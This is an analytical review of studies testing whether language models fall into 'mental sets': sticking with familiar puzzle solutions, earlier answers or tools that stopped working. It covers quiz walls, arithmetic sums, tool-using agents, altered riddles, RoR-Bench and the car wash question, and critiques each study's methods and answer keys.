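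Human contestants solved 285 of the 494 test walls. GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, solved at most seven. To find out how much the red herrings contributed to GPT-4's failures, the researchers swapped groups at random between walls, which kept each group intact but broke up most of the deliberate overlaps. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 then solved 59 walls instead of 6 and correctly identified 595 of the 1,976 groups instead of 239.

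The red herrings clearly hurt GPT-4's performance, but it still missed 70% of the groups after the swap. Many groups require obscure British knowledge, such as the names of professional snooker players, which probably explains many of the remaining misses. GPT-4 did far better on a third version with no red herrings, solving between 279 and 471 walls, but that version uses plain categories and synonyms, which are easier anyway.

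These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Zhong and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode switched off, and the model still did worse than people on the original walls.

Being distracted by a red herring is different from having a practised set, because the misleading clues are part of the problem and the model hasn't first solved several other walls by looking for historical figures. Psychologists can create fixation by showing people the wrong answers beforehand, as Wiley did with the baseball puzzles, but the wall experiment had no such stage.

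The researchers put solved walls in some prompts, which was the closest thing to practice. GPT-4 solved six walls with no examples and three with ten examples, a difference too small to interpret. The connections also change from wall to wall, so the examples probably taught the format of the answer more than any method. Alavi Naeini and colleagues suggest that similar words in the examples could have acted as red herrings. That would be closer to a mental set, but they didn't test it.

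### Easy sums after hard ones

*Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* follows the human experiments much more closely. It takes its equations from DeCaro's study, in which some sums need several steps and others have a shortcut. The researchers gave six complex sums and six shortcut sums to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters). The models attempted each type on its own and after the other type. The table shows how many of the six shortcut sums they got right.

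| Model | Direct answer, shortcut sums alone | Direct answer, after complex sums | Step by step, shortcut sums alone | Step by step, after complex sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Solving complex sums first did not lengthen the models' solutions to the shortcut sums, as it should have if it had created a set. Correct solutions took one step when the models answered directly and three when they reasoned step by step, whichever type of sum came first.

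The researchers infer a mental set because the number of steps rose from one to three. But asking a model to write out its steps will produce more steps whether or not it has a set. The single step in the direct answers doesn't show flexibility either, because a model that writes only "14" could have reached it by either method. To look for a set, the researchers would have had to check whether the model cancelled the repeated number in its written working. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence that models have significant mental sets in mathematics.

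GPT-4o's accuracy in direct answers rose from 0.33 to 0.66 after the complex sums, whereas interference would have lowered it. But the difference is only two sums out of six. If we distribute six correct answers at random between two sets of six problems, the sets will differ by at least two correct answers about 57% of the time.

The printed answer key also contains three errors. For the complex sum 15 + 3 + 9 = 13 + _, it gives 11 instead of 14. For the shortcut sums 9 + 7 + 6 = _ + 6 and 14 + 5 + 3 = _ + 3, it gives 15 both times, but the correct answers are 16 and 19. If the researchers scored the models against this key, a model that solved everything correctly would get only four of the six shortcut sums and five of the six complex ones, which are the highest scores in the results. GPT-4o reached both scores in both orders when it reasoned step by step, so it may have made no mistakes.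 The key could also explain the study's odd finding that the two larger models did better on complex sums than on shortcut sums when they reasoned step by step.

### Keeping to an earlier answer

A model's own earlier attempt at a problem can also mislead it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, spread problems over several messages. The user either added the conditions one at a time or started with some wrong values and corrected them later. Models often failed to take the new information into account, even when the user had explicitly corrected the earlier values.

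To trace the cause, the researchers selected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, on problems the model solved more than 70% of the time when it got all the information in one message. This selection serves much the same purpose as a reworded control. GPT-4o, acting as judge, attributed 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier responses and the rest to new mistakes in the last response. Correct final answers resembled the previous response about as closely as wrong ones did, so the models apparently kept their earlier work largely regardless of its quality.

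The two responses will inevitably resemble each other somewhat, because they deal with the same problem. More importantly, these models keep to an earlier answer, which may never have been right, while Luchins's participants carried a successful method over to new problems. The effect is more like the way early steps can constrain later ones within a single answer.

Chen and colleagues also trained models to resist it. They rewarded a final response more if the original model would likely have written it if given all the information at once. This worked better than standard fine-tuning, and training on mathematics also helped with programming.

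### When the rule changes without notice

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test does give the solver a period of success with one rule. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. Once the person has found the rule, the experimenter changes it without saying so. The old rule then gives wrong answers, just as the practised method fails in Luchins's extinction problem.

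Song and colleagues cite an early result in which ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo got only 25.1% right after the rule changed from colour to shape. Newer models do much better. According to Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can identify the rules effectively, while weaker models still tend to persist with old ones. In one study in their review, 350 people mostly made occasional slips, while models were more likely to keep sorting by the old rule. The test is famous, so a model's good score might partly reflect training on descriptions of the rule change.

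*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) turned the idea into a less recognisable task for agents, which are models that carry out work by calling software tools. The agent arranges meetings by looking up a free time and drafting a message. It has three groups of look-up tools, A, B and C, which do the same job, but only one group works at a time. The others return only a failure message, and the tools' names and descriptions don't show which group is working.

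The schedule branches as follows:

1. Group A works for turns 1 to 15.
2. Group B works for turns 16 to 40.
3. Ye then resumes the saved session in three separate versions. In one A works again, in another B continues to work, and in the third C works for the first time.
4. After turn 65, the two versions in which the working group changed each split into three in the same way, and run to turn 90.

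In the no-shift control, B continues to work. All three versions share the same history up to turn 40, so a consistent difference between them must come from the change. Ye ran 16 of these trees for each of four models.

The main score is set-shifting accuracy. Let the target share $s_k$ be the fraction of look-up calls that go to the working group in the $k$-th period after turn 15. The accuracy is the product of these shares:

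$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn has a target share of 0.5, so its accuracy over three periods is only 0.125, even though it finds a meeting time on every turn. For this reason, Ye also measures task completion, the proportion of turns in which the agent calls at least one working look-up tool and all the necessary supporting tools, without taking a forbidden action such as sending an email unasked. The single-routine rate measures rigidity as the proportion of periods in which the agent uses the same combination of groups on every turn that includes a look-up.

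| Model | Single-routine rate | Completion when B continues | Completion after change to C | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, adaptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mimo-v2.5 | 66% | 100% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 50% | 94% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 66% | 80% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| gpt-5.5 | 9% | 98% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 has almost the lowest accuracy with the ordinary prompt, but it completes the most tasks after the change to C. It usually calls the working group along with one or both of the others and keeps varying the combination. The extra calls are wasteful, like the long solutions to Luchins's critical problems, but they don't come from a fixed routine.

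They may come from uncertainty about whether the tools are interchangeable. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when the descriptions presented them as competing providers.

### Did the agents have a set?

An agent that fails to find C shows a set only if it had already settled on B. Ye counts an agent as settled if at least 80% of its look-up calls went to B during turns 36 to 40. DeepSeek met this standard in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10, but GPT-5.5 and mimo each met it in only two, and mimo seems to have had trouble forming a set at all. In their settled runs, DeepSeek went back to B every time it missed C, and Gemini did so 93% of the time.

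The DeepSeek and Gemini runs are better evidence of a set formed within a session than the quiz walls or the sums. But they have no untrained control group like Luchins's, because every agent used the other tools before it encountered C. An agent that is bad at exploring might have missed C even without using the other tools first.

A smaller test with different agent software gives a partial answer. At the start of the session, when A worked, DeepSeek called a working tool on every turn. After the change to B, it called no working tool on 72% of turns. DeepSeek can therefore find a working group when it has no history to follow. But group A includes a tool called "calendar_lookup", an obvious first choice for arranging a meeting, so A may have been easier to find. Ye checked for this by swapping the groups' roles, but only with GPT-5.5.

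One DeepSeek run doesn't fit the idea that success creates the set. The agent chose A at the start and never switched. By the time C took over, A had worked for 15 turns and failed for 25. The user wanted a morning meeting. The agent tried two tools from A, wrote "All failed", took an afternoon time from a time zone tool and drafted the message. It did the same for the next 24 turns, changing only the names and dates. A simpler explanation is that the model was continuing the pattern in its own earlier text, including the failures.

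Ye made the failure messages clearer by stating that the broken tools were temporarily unavailable. This barely changed the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, although Ye tried it on only a few runs.

An adaptive prompt helped these two models much more. It told the agent to keep using whichever tool had just worked, to switch groups as soon as one failed, and not to mix groups in the same turn. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but this gain is less impressive than it looks because the prompt forbade the mixing that had kept its score low. The result for DeepSeek is more informative. The proportion of its turns after the change to C in which it called no working look-up tool fell from 36% to zero.

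Unlike Luchins's "Don't be blind", this prompt states the right policy, so its effect is weak evidence about whether a general warning would work. DeepSeek's result shows that it could switch tools, so inability doesn't explain its earlier failure to do so. The same prompt raised mimo's accuracy only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. Those two models may have been unable to follow the policy at all, in which case their failures would not count as a mental set.

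## Famous puzzles made trivial

Experimenters can test for a mental set that comes from training, without using practice problems, by changing a puzzle that models already know so that the familiar solution no longer fits. In 2025, Malek and colleagues did this with 97 well-known logic puzzles and brainteasers. They made the smallest edit they could to each one, aiming to make the answer obvious by common sense, and called the results unpuzzles. They report no human scores, so "obvious" is their own judgment.

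One of the original puzzles has 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third switches every third one between open and closed, and so on up to the hundredth person. The ten lockers whose numbers are perfect squares end up open. The trivial version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open. Google's Gemini answered ten both times. Another original asks how to find one counterfeit coin among twelve with three weighings, while in its trivial version all twelve are counterfeit.

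The researchers also made reworded controls for the 64 trivial puzzles whose answer is a number or one of a few categories. They used OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 and a Gemini Flash model to move each puzzle to a new setting while keeping its logic, then checked the results and edited some.

### The chameleon puzzle

An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

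Communications of the ACM's *Puzzled* (2009) traces the puzzle to a 1984 mathematics competition, the Tournament of the Towns. GeeksforGeeks' *Puzzle*, a web page last updated in January 2023, gives the same numbers and a full solution, so the puzzle could easily have been in the models' training data.

The solution uses remainders on division by 3. If a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, the counts change like this:

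$$(p, y, m) \to (p-1,\; y-1,\; m+2)$$

The other two kinds of meeting work the same way. Adding 2 to a number has the same effect on its remainder as subtracting 1, because the two results differ by 3. Every meeting therefore moves all three remainders down by one, with 0 going round to 2. The counts 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders 1, 0 and 2. After one meeting the remainders are 0, 2 and 1, after two they are 2, 1 and 0, and after three they are back where they started. The three remainders always differ, so no two counts can ever be equal. If all 45 chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be zero, so the chameleons can never all become the same colour.

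The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the same number as yellow ones. If each purple chameleon meets a yellow one, the 15 meetings turn all 30 maroon. All 47 chameleons are then maroon, so the answer is yes.

In the reworded control, an area has 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. If each Spurs fan meets a different Arsenal fan, everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

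### A right answer from an incomplete argument

o1 correctly answered yes to the trivial chameleon puzzle, but it didn't pair off the two equal groups. It used the kind of argument that solves the original, based on the quantity

$$S = P + 2Y \pmod 3,$$

where $P$ and $Y$ are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons. $S$ is an invariant, meaning that no meeting can change it. At the start, $S$ is 15 + 30 = 45, which leaves remainder 0. o1 then worked out $S$ for each possible ending. It is 2 if all 47 chameleons are purple, 1 if they are all yellow and 0 if they are all maroon. o1 concluded that maroon was the only colour they could all become, and that they could therefore all become maroon.

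The first conclusion follows from the argument, but the second doesn't. An invariant can prove that an ending is impossible, but not that an ending with the right value is reachable. Suppose the island has only three purple chameleons. $S$ is 3, which leaves remainder 0, the same as for three maroon chameleons. But all three stay purple, because no chameleons of different colours can meet.

To complete the proof, o1 needed to describe a series of meetings that turns every chameleon maroon. Communications of the ACM gives a general method for cases where two of the counts differ by a multiple of three. Chameleons from the larger of the two groups meet chameleons of the third colour until the two groups are equal, and then these pair off. An exercise on NRICH, a mathematics education site, requires both steps to turn 12 green, 15 brown and 18 yellow chameleons all green. One meeting between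 a yellow and a green chameleon leaves 11 green, 17 brown and 17 yellow, and 17 meetings between brown and yellow chameleons then turn them all green. The problem given to o1 had counts of 15, 15 and 17, so it required only the second step. o1 left out this easy step and instead included the hard part of the solution to a different problem.

Gemini 1.5 Pro also tried to reuse the remainder method on the trivial version, but it gave the old answer, no, which is wrong here. It wrote that the remainders would be 0, 0 and 1 if all the chameleons were maroon. But 47 divided by 3 leaves remainder 2, so they would be 0, 0 and 2, the same as at the start. Without this arithmetic error, its argument would not have ruled out maroon either.

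### Results on all 97 puzzles

Four people marked the answers, usually one person per answer. For eight of the models, they also counted the answers with context corruption (leftovers from the original puzzle) and those bad enough to qualify as delirium.

| Model | Originals solved | Trivial versions solved | Context corruption, out of 97 | Delirium, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 80 | 40 |
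| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 76 | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 63 | 26 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 56 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 59 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 41 | 14 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 38 | 22 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | not counted | not counted |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 34 | 20 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | not counted | not counted |

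Every model did worse on the trivial versions, by between 13.4 percentage points (o3) and 61.9 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Malek and colleagues give a range of 9.1 to 54 in their text, which doesn't match their table. All of these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the scores don't necessarily describe current models.

The last four models in the table, all reasoning models, did best on the trivial versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can also write a long reasoning trace, but the researchers ran it without one. A long trace doesn't always help, though. On the set of 64 puzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 36% of the trivial versions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53%.

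Most of the wrong answers showed context corruption, meaning they contained material from the original puzzle. The share ranged from 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some right answers contained such material too. GPT-4o solved only 19 of the trivial puzzles, and 13 of those solutions had context corruption. o1 solved 58, and 6 of its solutions had it, including the chameleon solution. The researchers didn't count context corruption for o3 and R1, which often gave little more than a final answer, but they report that when these two models were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle.

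### Three kinds of leftover

o1's answer to the Linda problem is a clear case of delirium. The original, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes Linda as a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. It asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The trivial version adds to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is active in the feminist movement. The second is given as a fact. o1 recognised the problem, listed the options from "the classic form", explained why a combination can't be more probable than one of its parts, and answered that Linda is a bank teller.

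In another case, o1 changed the facts to fit the old answer. In the original riddle, one duck has two others ahead of it, another has two behind it, and one is in the middle, so three ducks in a row are enough. In the trivial version, two ducks are in front of a chicken, two are behind it and one is to its left, so there are five ducks. But o1 answered three, explaining that the chicken was one of the ducks, nicknamed "Chicken".

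The leftover material can also come from a different puzzle. In one trivial version, a man in the dark has 21 blue, 15 black and 17 red socks, and the question is how many he must take out to have one for each foot. The intended answer is two. o1 answered four, the number he needs to be sure of a matching pair with three colours. The original puzzle is about getting a pair of black socks and has a different answer, and Malek and colleagues think o1 copied the solution to another sock puzzle. I would not put much weight on this example, since many people would assume the socks should match.

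### The reworded controls

The table shows the percentage solved in each version of the 64 puzzles that have a reworded control.

| Model | Originals | Trivial versions | Reworded controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
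| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |

All nine models did better on the controls than on the trivial versions. GPT-4o solved 33 controls and 21 trivial versions, so it failed the trivial versions of at least 12 puzzles that it could solve in the new wording, and inability can't explain those failures.

It may explain many of the others. o1 failed 32 trivial versions, but it also failed 26 controls whose answers were supposed to be just as obvious. The totals don't show how often it failed both versions of the same puzzle.

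o3 is the exception to the main result. It solved 48 of the trivial versions and 47 of the originals, so on these puzzles the gap had vanished. Its score on the trivial versions was almost the same as on the full set, however, while its score on the originals was much lower. In the full set of 97, o3 missed 12 originals. In this subset of 64, it missed 17, which is impossible if both tables count the same answers in the same way. The researchers must have run the models again or marked them differently.

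Mistakes in the answer key could have contributed. The printed answer to the original puzzle about the black socks is 38, but the first 38 socks could all be blue or red, so the man needs 40 to be certain of a black pair. A model that answered 40 would lose a point if graded against the printed answer. Given these problems, o3's result is better evidence that the gap had become small than that it had disappeared.

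### Memory or wording?

The way the researchers chose the puzzles exaggerates the difference between the trivial versions and the controls. Their instructions told the puzzle writers to check that large models still fell back on the original solution or answer, and to try another edit if the models didn't. They kept a reworded control only once the model that wrote it had solved it. Because the researchers picked the trivial versions for being misleading, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 17.5% on them is a poor guide to how often it would fail on altered puzzles in general.

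This selection may also make the newer models look better than they are. The researchers consulted one of their puzzle sites in October 2024, six months before the version of o3 they tested was released. If they chose the edits around then, they chose ones that misled older models, and o3 might be misled by different ones.

The experiment also lacks a fourth version of each puzzle, which would keep the original logic but change the wording. If new wording simply makes problems clearer, it should also help models solve the original puzzles. If models rely on memory, it should make them do worse on the originals, because the remembered solution is correct and the new wording makes it harder to retrieve.

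In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested models on famous probability paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same logic. The models solved nearly all the classic versions, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average on the disguised ones. Some of the stronger models recognized the disguised problems, so the true benefit of familiar wording may be larger.

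Avena and colleagues also reversed the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant does better by switching. In their version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable one. The host can't tell the sheep apart and opens an unchosen door with a sheep behind it, which turns out to be the ordinary one. The contestant's first choice had an equal chance of being any of the three:

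- If it was the valuable sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one.
- If it was the ordinary sheep, the host had to show the valuable one, which didn't happen.
- If it was the car, the host would show the ordinary sheep half the time.

The first case is now twice as likely as the third, so the contestant wins by staying two times out of three. Several models still gave the old answer, which is to switch. Familiarity thus helped models when the remembered solution was right and hurt some when it was wrong, as expected if they were relying on memory.

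New wording doesn't usually make questions easier for models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, paraphrased the questions of six multiple-choice tests and gave them to 34 models, whose scores fell significantly. This makes it less likely that models did better on Malek and colleagues' controls just because the wording was new. But those controls also had new settings and sometimes new numbers, and Malek and colleagues had filtered out the ones that the rewriting model got wrong.

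The football version of the chameleon puzzle has the same simple solution but more possible endings. The numbers 31, 31 and 49 all leave remainder 1 when divided by 3, so any of the three teams could win over everybody, whereas the chameleons can only all become maroon. A model that tries the old remainder argument will therefore find three permitted endings instead of one.

Familiar wording might also mislead a model by suggesting that the question has a trick, without triggering recall of a particular solution. This doesn't easily explain the Linda answer, because o1 reproduced an option that appears in the original but not in the prompt, so it must have had some memory of the original. For failures without such traces, a separate measure of memory would help. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured memory in newer models in *The Riddle Riddle* and found that the better a model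 could recite a riddle from its opening words, the less accurate it was on the altered version.

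## School problems with one condition changed

The most charitable explanation for a model giving the original problem's answer is that it treated the change as a typo. Yan and colleagues tested this explanation with RoR-Bench, a set of simple Chinese problems, mostly at elementary-school level.

Seventeen people collected the original problems from the internet, mainly from brain teasers and children's puzzles, and then altered them. The set has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs of problems about an image. Each altered problem had to require a completely different solution, so they couldn't change only the numbers. It also had to have a single reasonable answer and stay as close as possible to the original wording. At least one of six moderators checked each pair.

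In one original, two cars set off at the same time from cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. The distance between them shrinks by 130 km every hour, so they meet after

$$\frac{300}{60 + 70} = \frac{30}{13} \approx 2.3 \text{ hours.}$$

The printed answer, 30/12, is a mistake. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The two Chinese versions differ by one character, so the change could look like a typing error. The English translation, "in the opposite directions", is ambiguous, because cars driving towards each other also travel in opposite directions. Yan and colleagues therefore tried another version, in which the eastern car drives east and the western car drives west. OpenAI's o1 still got it wrong, although this wording can't be explained as a typing error.

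### Taking the wording literally

The researchers gave 23 models each text problem five times. They then repeated the test, this time telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should strictly follow the literal meaning. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models, all from early 2025 or before.

| Model | Originals | Altered | Originals, literal instruction | Altered, literal instruction |
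|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86 | 23 | 86 | 26 |
| o1 | 86 | 30 | 86 | 41 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86 | 19 | 87 | 17 |
| o3-mini-high | 86 | 25 | 87 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82 | 21 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 81 | 27 | 79 | 37 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77 | 27 | 72 | 35 |

Without the instruction, scores were on average 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. The reasoning models did well on the originals but had little or no advantage on the altered problems. o1 got 57% of the altered problems wrong all five times, so bad luck doesn't explain the failures.

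If the models had failed only because they treated the changed conditions as typing errors, and had acted on the instruction, their scores on the altered problems should have risen almost to the level of the originals. Instead, o1 closed about a fifth of the gap and R1 about a twentieth. Like Luchins's "Don't be blind", the instruction helped somewhat, but most of the effect remained.

It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 82 to 44. One of these problems is to decide whether a betting game with coins is fair. Gemini replied that this depended on the definition of "fair", and that the problem didn't ask whether the game was fair.

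These results rule out the simplest version of the typing-error explanation, in which telling a model that the wording is deliberate is enough to fix its answer. The model could still expect a typo too strongly for one instruction to overcome. Suppose that, among people who send the altered car problem, 50 mean "towards" for every one who means "away", and that those who mean "away" are five times as likely to add that the wording is correct. Even when a user adds this, the odds are still 10 to 1 that they made a mistake. These numbers are invented, but in their traces, some reasoning models do dismiss a stated condition as a typo.

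Another problem fits the explanation less well. A boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water takes 8 hours to go downstream from A to B in a current of 3 km/h. The task is to find how long the return takes. In the original, the boat sails downstream at 18 km/h and covers 144 km, so it needs 12 hours to return at 12 km/h. In the altered version, the boat drifts downstream at 3 km/h, so it covers only 24 km and needs 2 hours to return.

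o1 answered 12 hours. "Drifting" is an unlikely slip for "sailing", and the summary of o1's reasoning on OpenAI's website doesn't mention drifting at all. When the problem used both "floating" and "drifting", o1 noticed the difference. It seems to have overlooked the single word, not corrected it, although the summary may have left something out.

Yan and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before the altered problem. A user who already has the original answer probably isn't asking for it again, so a charitable reader should now take the change seriously. o1's score rose from 30 to 38, or to 49 with the literal instruction added. The result is hard to interpret because the familiar solution was now in the prompt and could itself have encouraged the old answer.

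### Problems with no solution

The typing-error explanation is most plausible for the 32 altered text problems that have no solution, such as finding the odd ball out with an inaccurate balance, because people seldom ask an impossible question on purpose. The models did especially badly on these problems, with o1 scoring 14 and R1 scoring 3. The literal instruction raised o1's score to 27, even though a guarantee that the problem is correct might suggest that it has a solution.

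The unsolvable problems account for only a small part of the overall fall. Without them, o1's score on the altered problems would have been about 34 instead of 30.

When Yan and colleagues added the literal instruction and one worked example of an unsolvable problem to the prompt, GPT-4.5's score on unsolvable problems rose from 13 to 58. GPT-4.5 could therefore recognise many of them when the prompt indicated that they might come up. R1 scored only 11 with the same additions. RoR-Bench has no reworded controls, so we can't tell how many of R1's remaining failures come from inability.

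The image problems, many of which use famous optical illusions, give some evidence that models get the altered versions wrong because they recognise the original. GPT-4.5 scored 91 on the originals and 18 on the altered versions. The OpenAI models with the largest drops often named the illusion in their answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually didn't, and its score dropped only from 63 to 38. But it also did much worse on the originals, which left less room for a drop.

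### Disputable items and the judge

At least one altered problem breaks the rule that each should have only one reasonable answer. In the original, four people who take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes to swim across a river share one swimming ring, which holds two people. A pair moves at the slower swimmer's speed, and somebody has to bring the ring back for the others. They must all cross within 17 minutes. In the altered version, the three fastest can swim without the ring, so everybody can cross at once in 10 minutes.

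o1 still had people bring the ring back, and Yan and colleagues count this as a failure. But the altered problem still asks how to cross within 17 minutes, and the original solution takes exactly 17. It is inefficient, like the long rule on Luchins's critical problems, but it answers the question as written. Yan and colleagues also included a few problems that ask for the price of apples and give only the price of pears. They kept the number small because a model could reasonably take these for typing errors.

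GPT-4o marked all the answers, although it scored only 21 on the altered problems itself. Marking was easier because it only had to compare each answer with the answer key. The researchers still had to tell it not to question the key, because otherwise it criticised the altered problem instead of marking the answer. That instruction may also have led it to mark correct answers wrong where the key was wrong, as it was for the original car problem.

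A later experiment suggests that this way of marking is fairly reliable when the answer key is correct. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge answers to pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement. When the judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with a simple answer-reading program on all 480 responses. When the instructions also described the requirement, even for questions where the edit had removed it, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those edited questions as wrong. Yan and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer for each version separately, so it avoided this error.

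Errors in the key and in marking could shift the scores by several points. They are unlikely to account for a fall of 52.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, chatbots made a similar error on a question whose wording had not been altered. A Mastodon user who wanted to wash a car asked four of them whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

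Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Five models always chose to drive, 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did. Wunderlich published the test for Opper, which sells access to models and promotes its own tools as a remedy for such errors. Opper therefore has a commercial interest in the result, but it also published the data, and others have found the same error.

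Opper also had another company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said they would drive. Wunderlich writes that this beats 48 of the 53 models, but by the article's own figures seven models did better than the people, which leaves 46. The human figure is hard to interpret because people may click through a poll without reading the question, and random clicks would produce wrong answers that have nothing to do with distance. In the study by Li and colleagues, trained raters noticed hidden requirements like this one in 96.5% of their ratings, though the researchers had used the same ratings to discard unclear questions.

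This question can be read charitably too, since it makes sense only if walking is an option, so perhaps the car is already at the car wash. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Marina Danilevsky makes the related argument that we learn little about a model from a deliberately murky question. Claude Opus 4.5 did once answer as if the car were already there, suggesting in Wunderlich's test that the user walk to the car wash and then drive the car through. But the typical wrong answer Wunderlich describes was about saving fuel and protecting the environment.

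Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, provides better evidence against this reading. The car wash was 100 metres away this time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking in all 20 trials. When Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself in 19 of them. The follow-up question gives a strong hint, but the model evidently had the necessary knowledge.

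Jo then told the model that the car was parked in the driveway, and it chose to drive in 6 of 20 trials. When Jo asked it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it chose to drive in 17 of 20. The task it wrote down was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those trials, and about the person in the other three.

This remedy can fail in longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same four steps. With the steps inside two longer prompts of the kind a commercial product might use, it gave 0 and 6 correct answers out of 20. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there.

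### How distance competes with the need for a car

Li and colleagues measured what the models do with the distance. They took seven models with downloadable weights and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. They did this at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 km, first for the car wash and then for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. The score at distance $d$ is

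$$s(d) = \log \frac{p(\text{walk})}{p(\text{drive})},$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking.

If the need for the car settled the question, the car wash score would be negative at every distance. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop score, but from a lower starting point:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta, \quad \delta < 0.$$

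The purpose of the trip thus had some effect on the models' answers, but usually not enough to outweigh a short distance. The table shows the shortest tested distance at which each model preferred driving.

| Model | Coffee shop | Car wash |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | never | 3 km |
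| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 m | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B answered the car wash question correctly at every distance, but only because it showed little preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give their reasoning, it was right once in ten attempts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has taken the car into account.

For this reason, Li and colleagues tested ten models, two of them from the distance experiment, on 100 of their paired questions in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the hidden requirement applied, but it answered 18% of the questions where the requirement didn't apply as if it did. The models did worst where an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They got 73% of these questions right, and at least 92% for every other kind of requirement. On average, they chose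 to drive only 46% of the time when asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Other retests also show mixed progress. Danilevsky said that the viral question no longer works because "it's been learned". But in *I want to wash my car*, a poll on Opper's site, GPT-5.5 still recommended walking, while Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive. Each model answered only once. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks got wrong answers in 21 of 51 runs in May 2026. Every GPT model tested failed with its thinking mode off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. These results also come from single runs, but they fit the view of Chris Hay, another IBM researcher, that the failures come mostly from small models and from models with thinking switched off.

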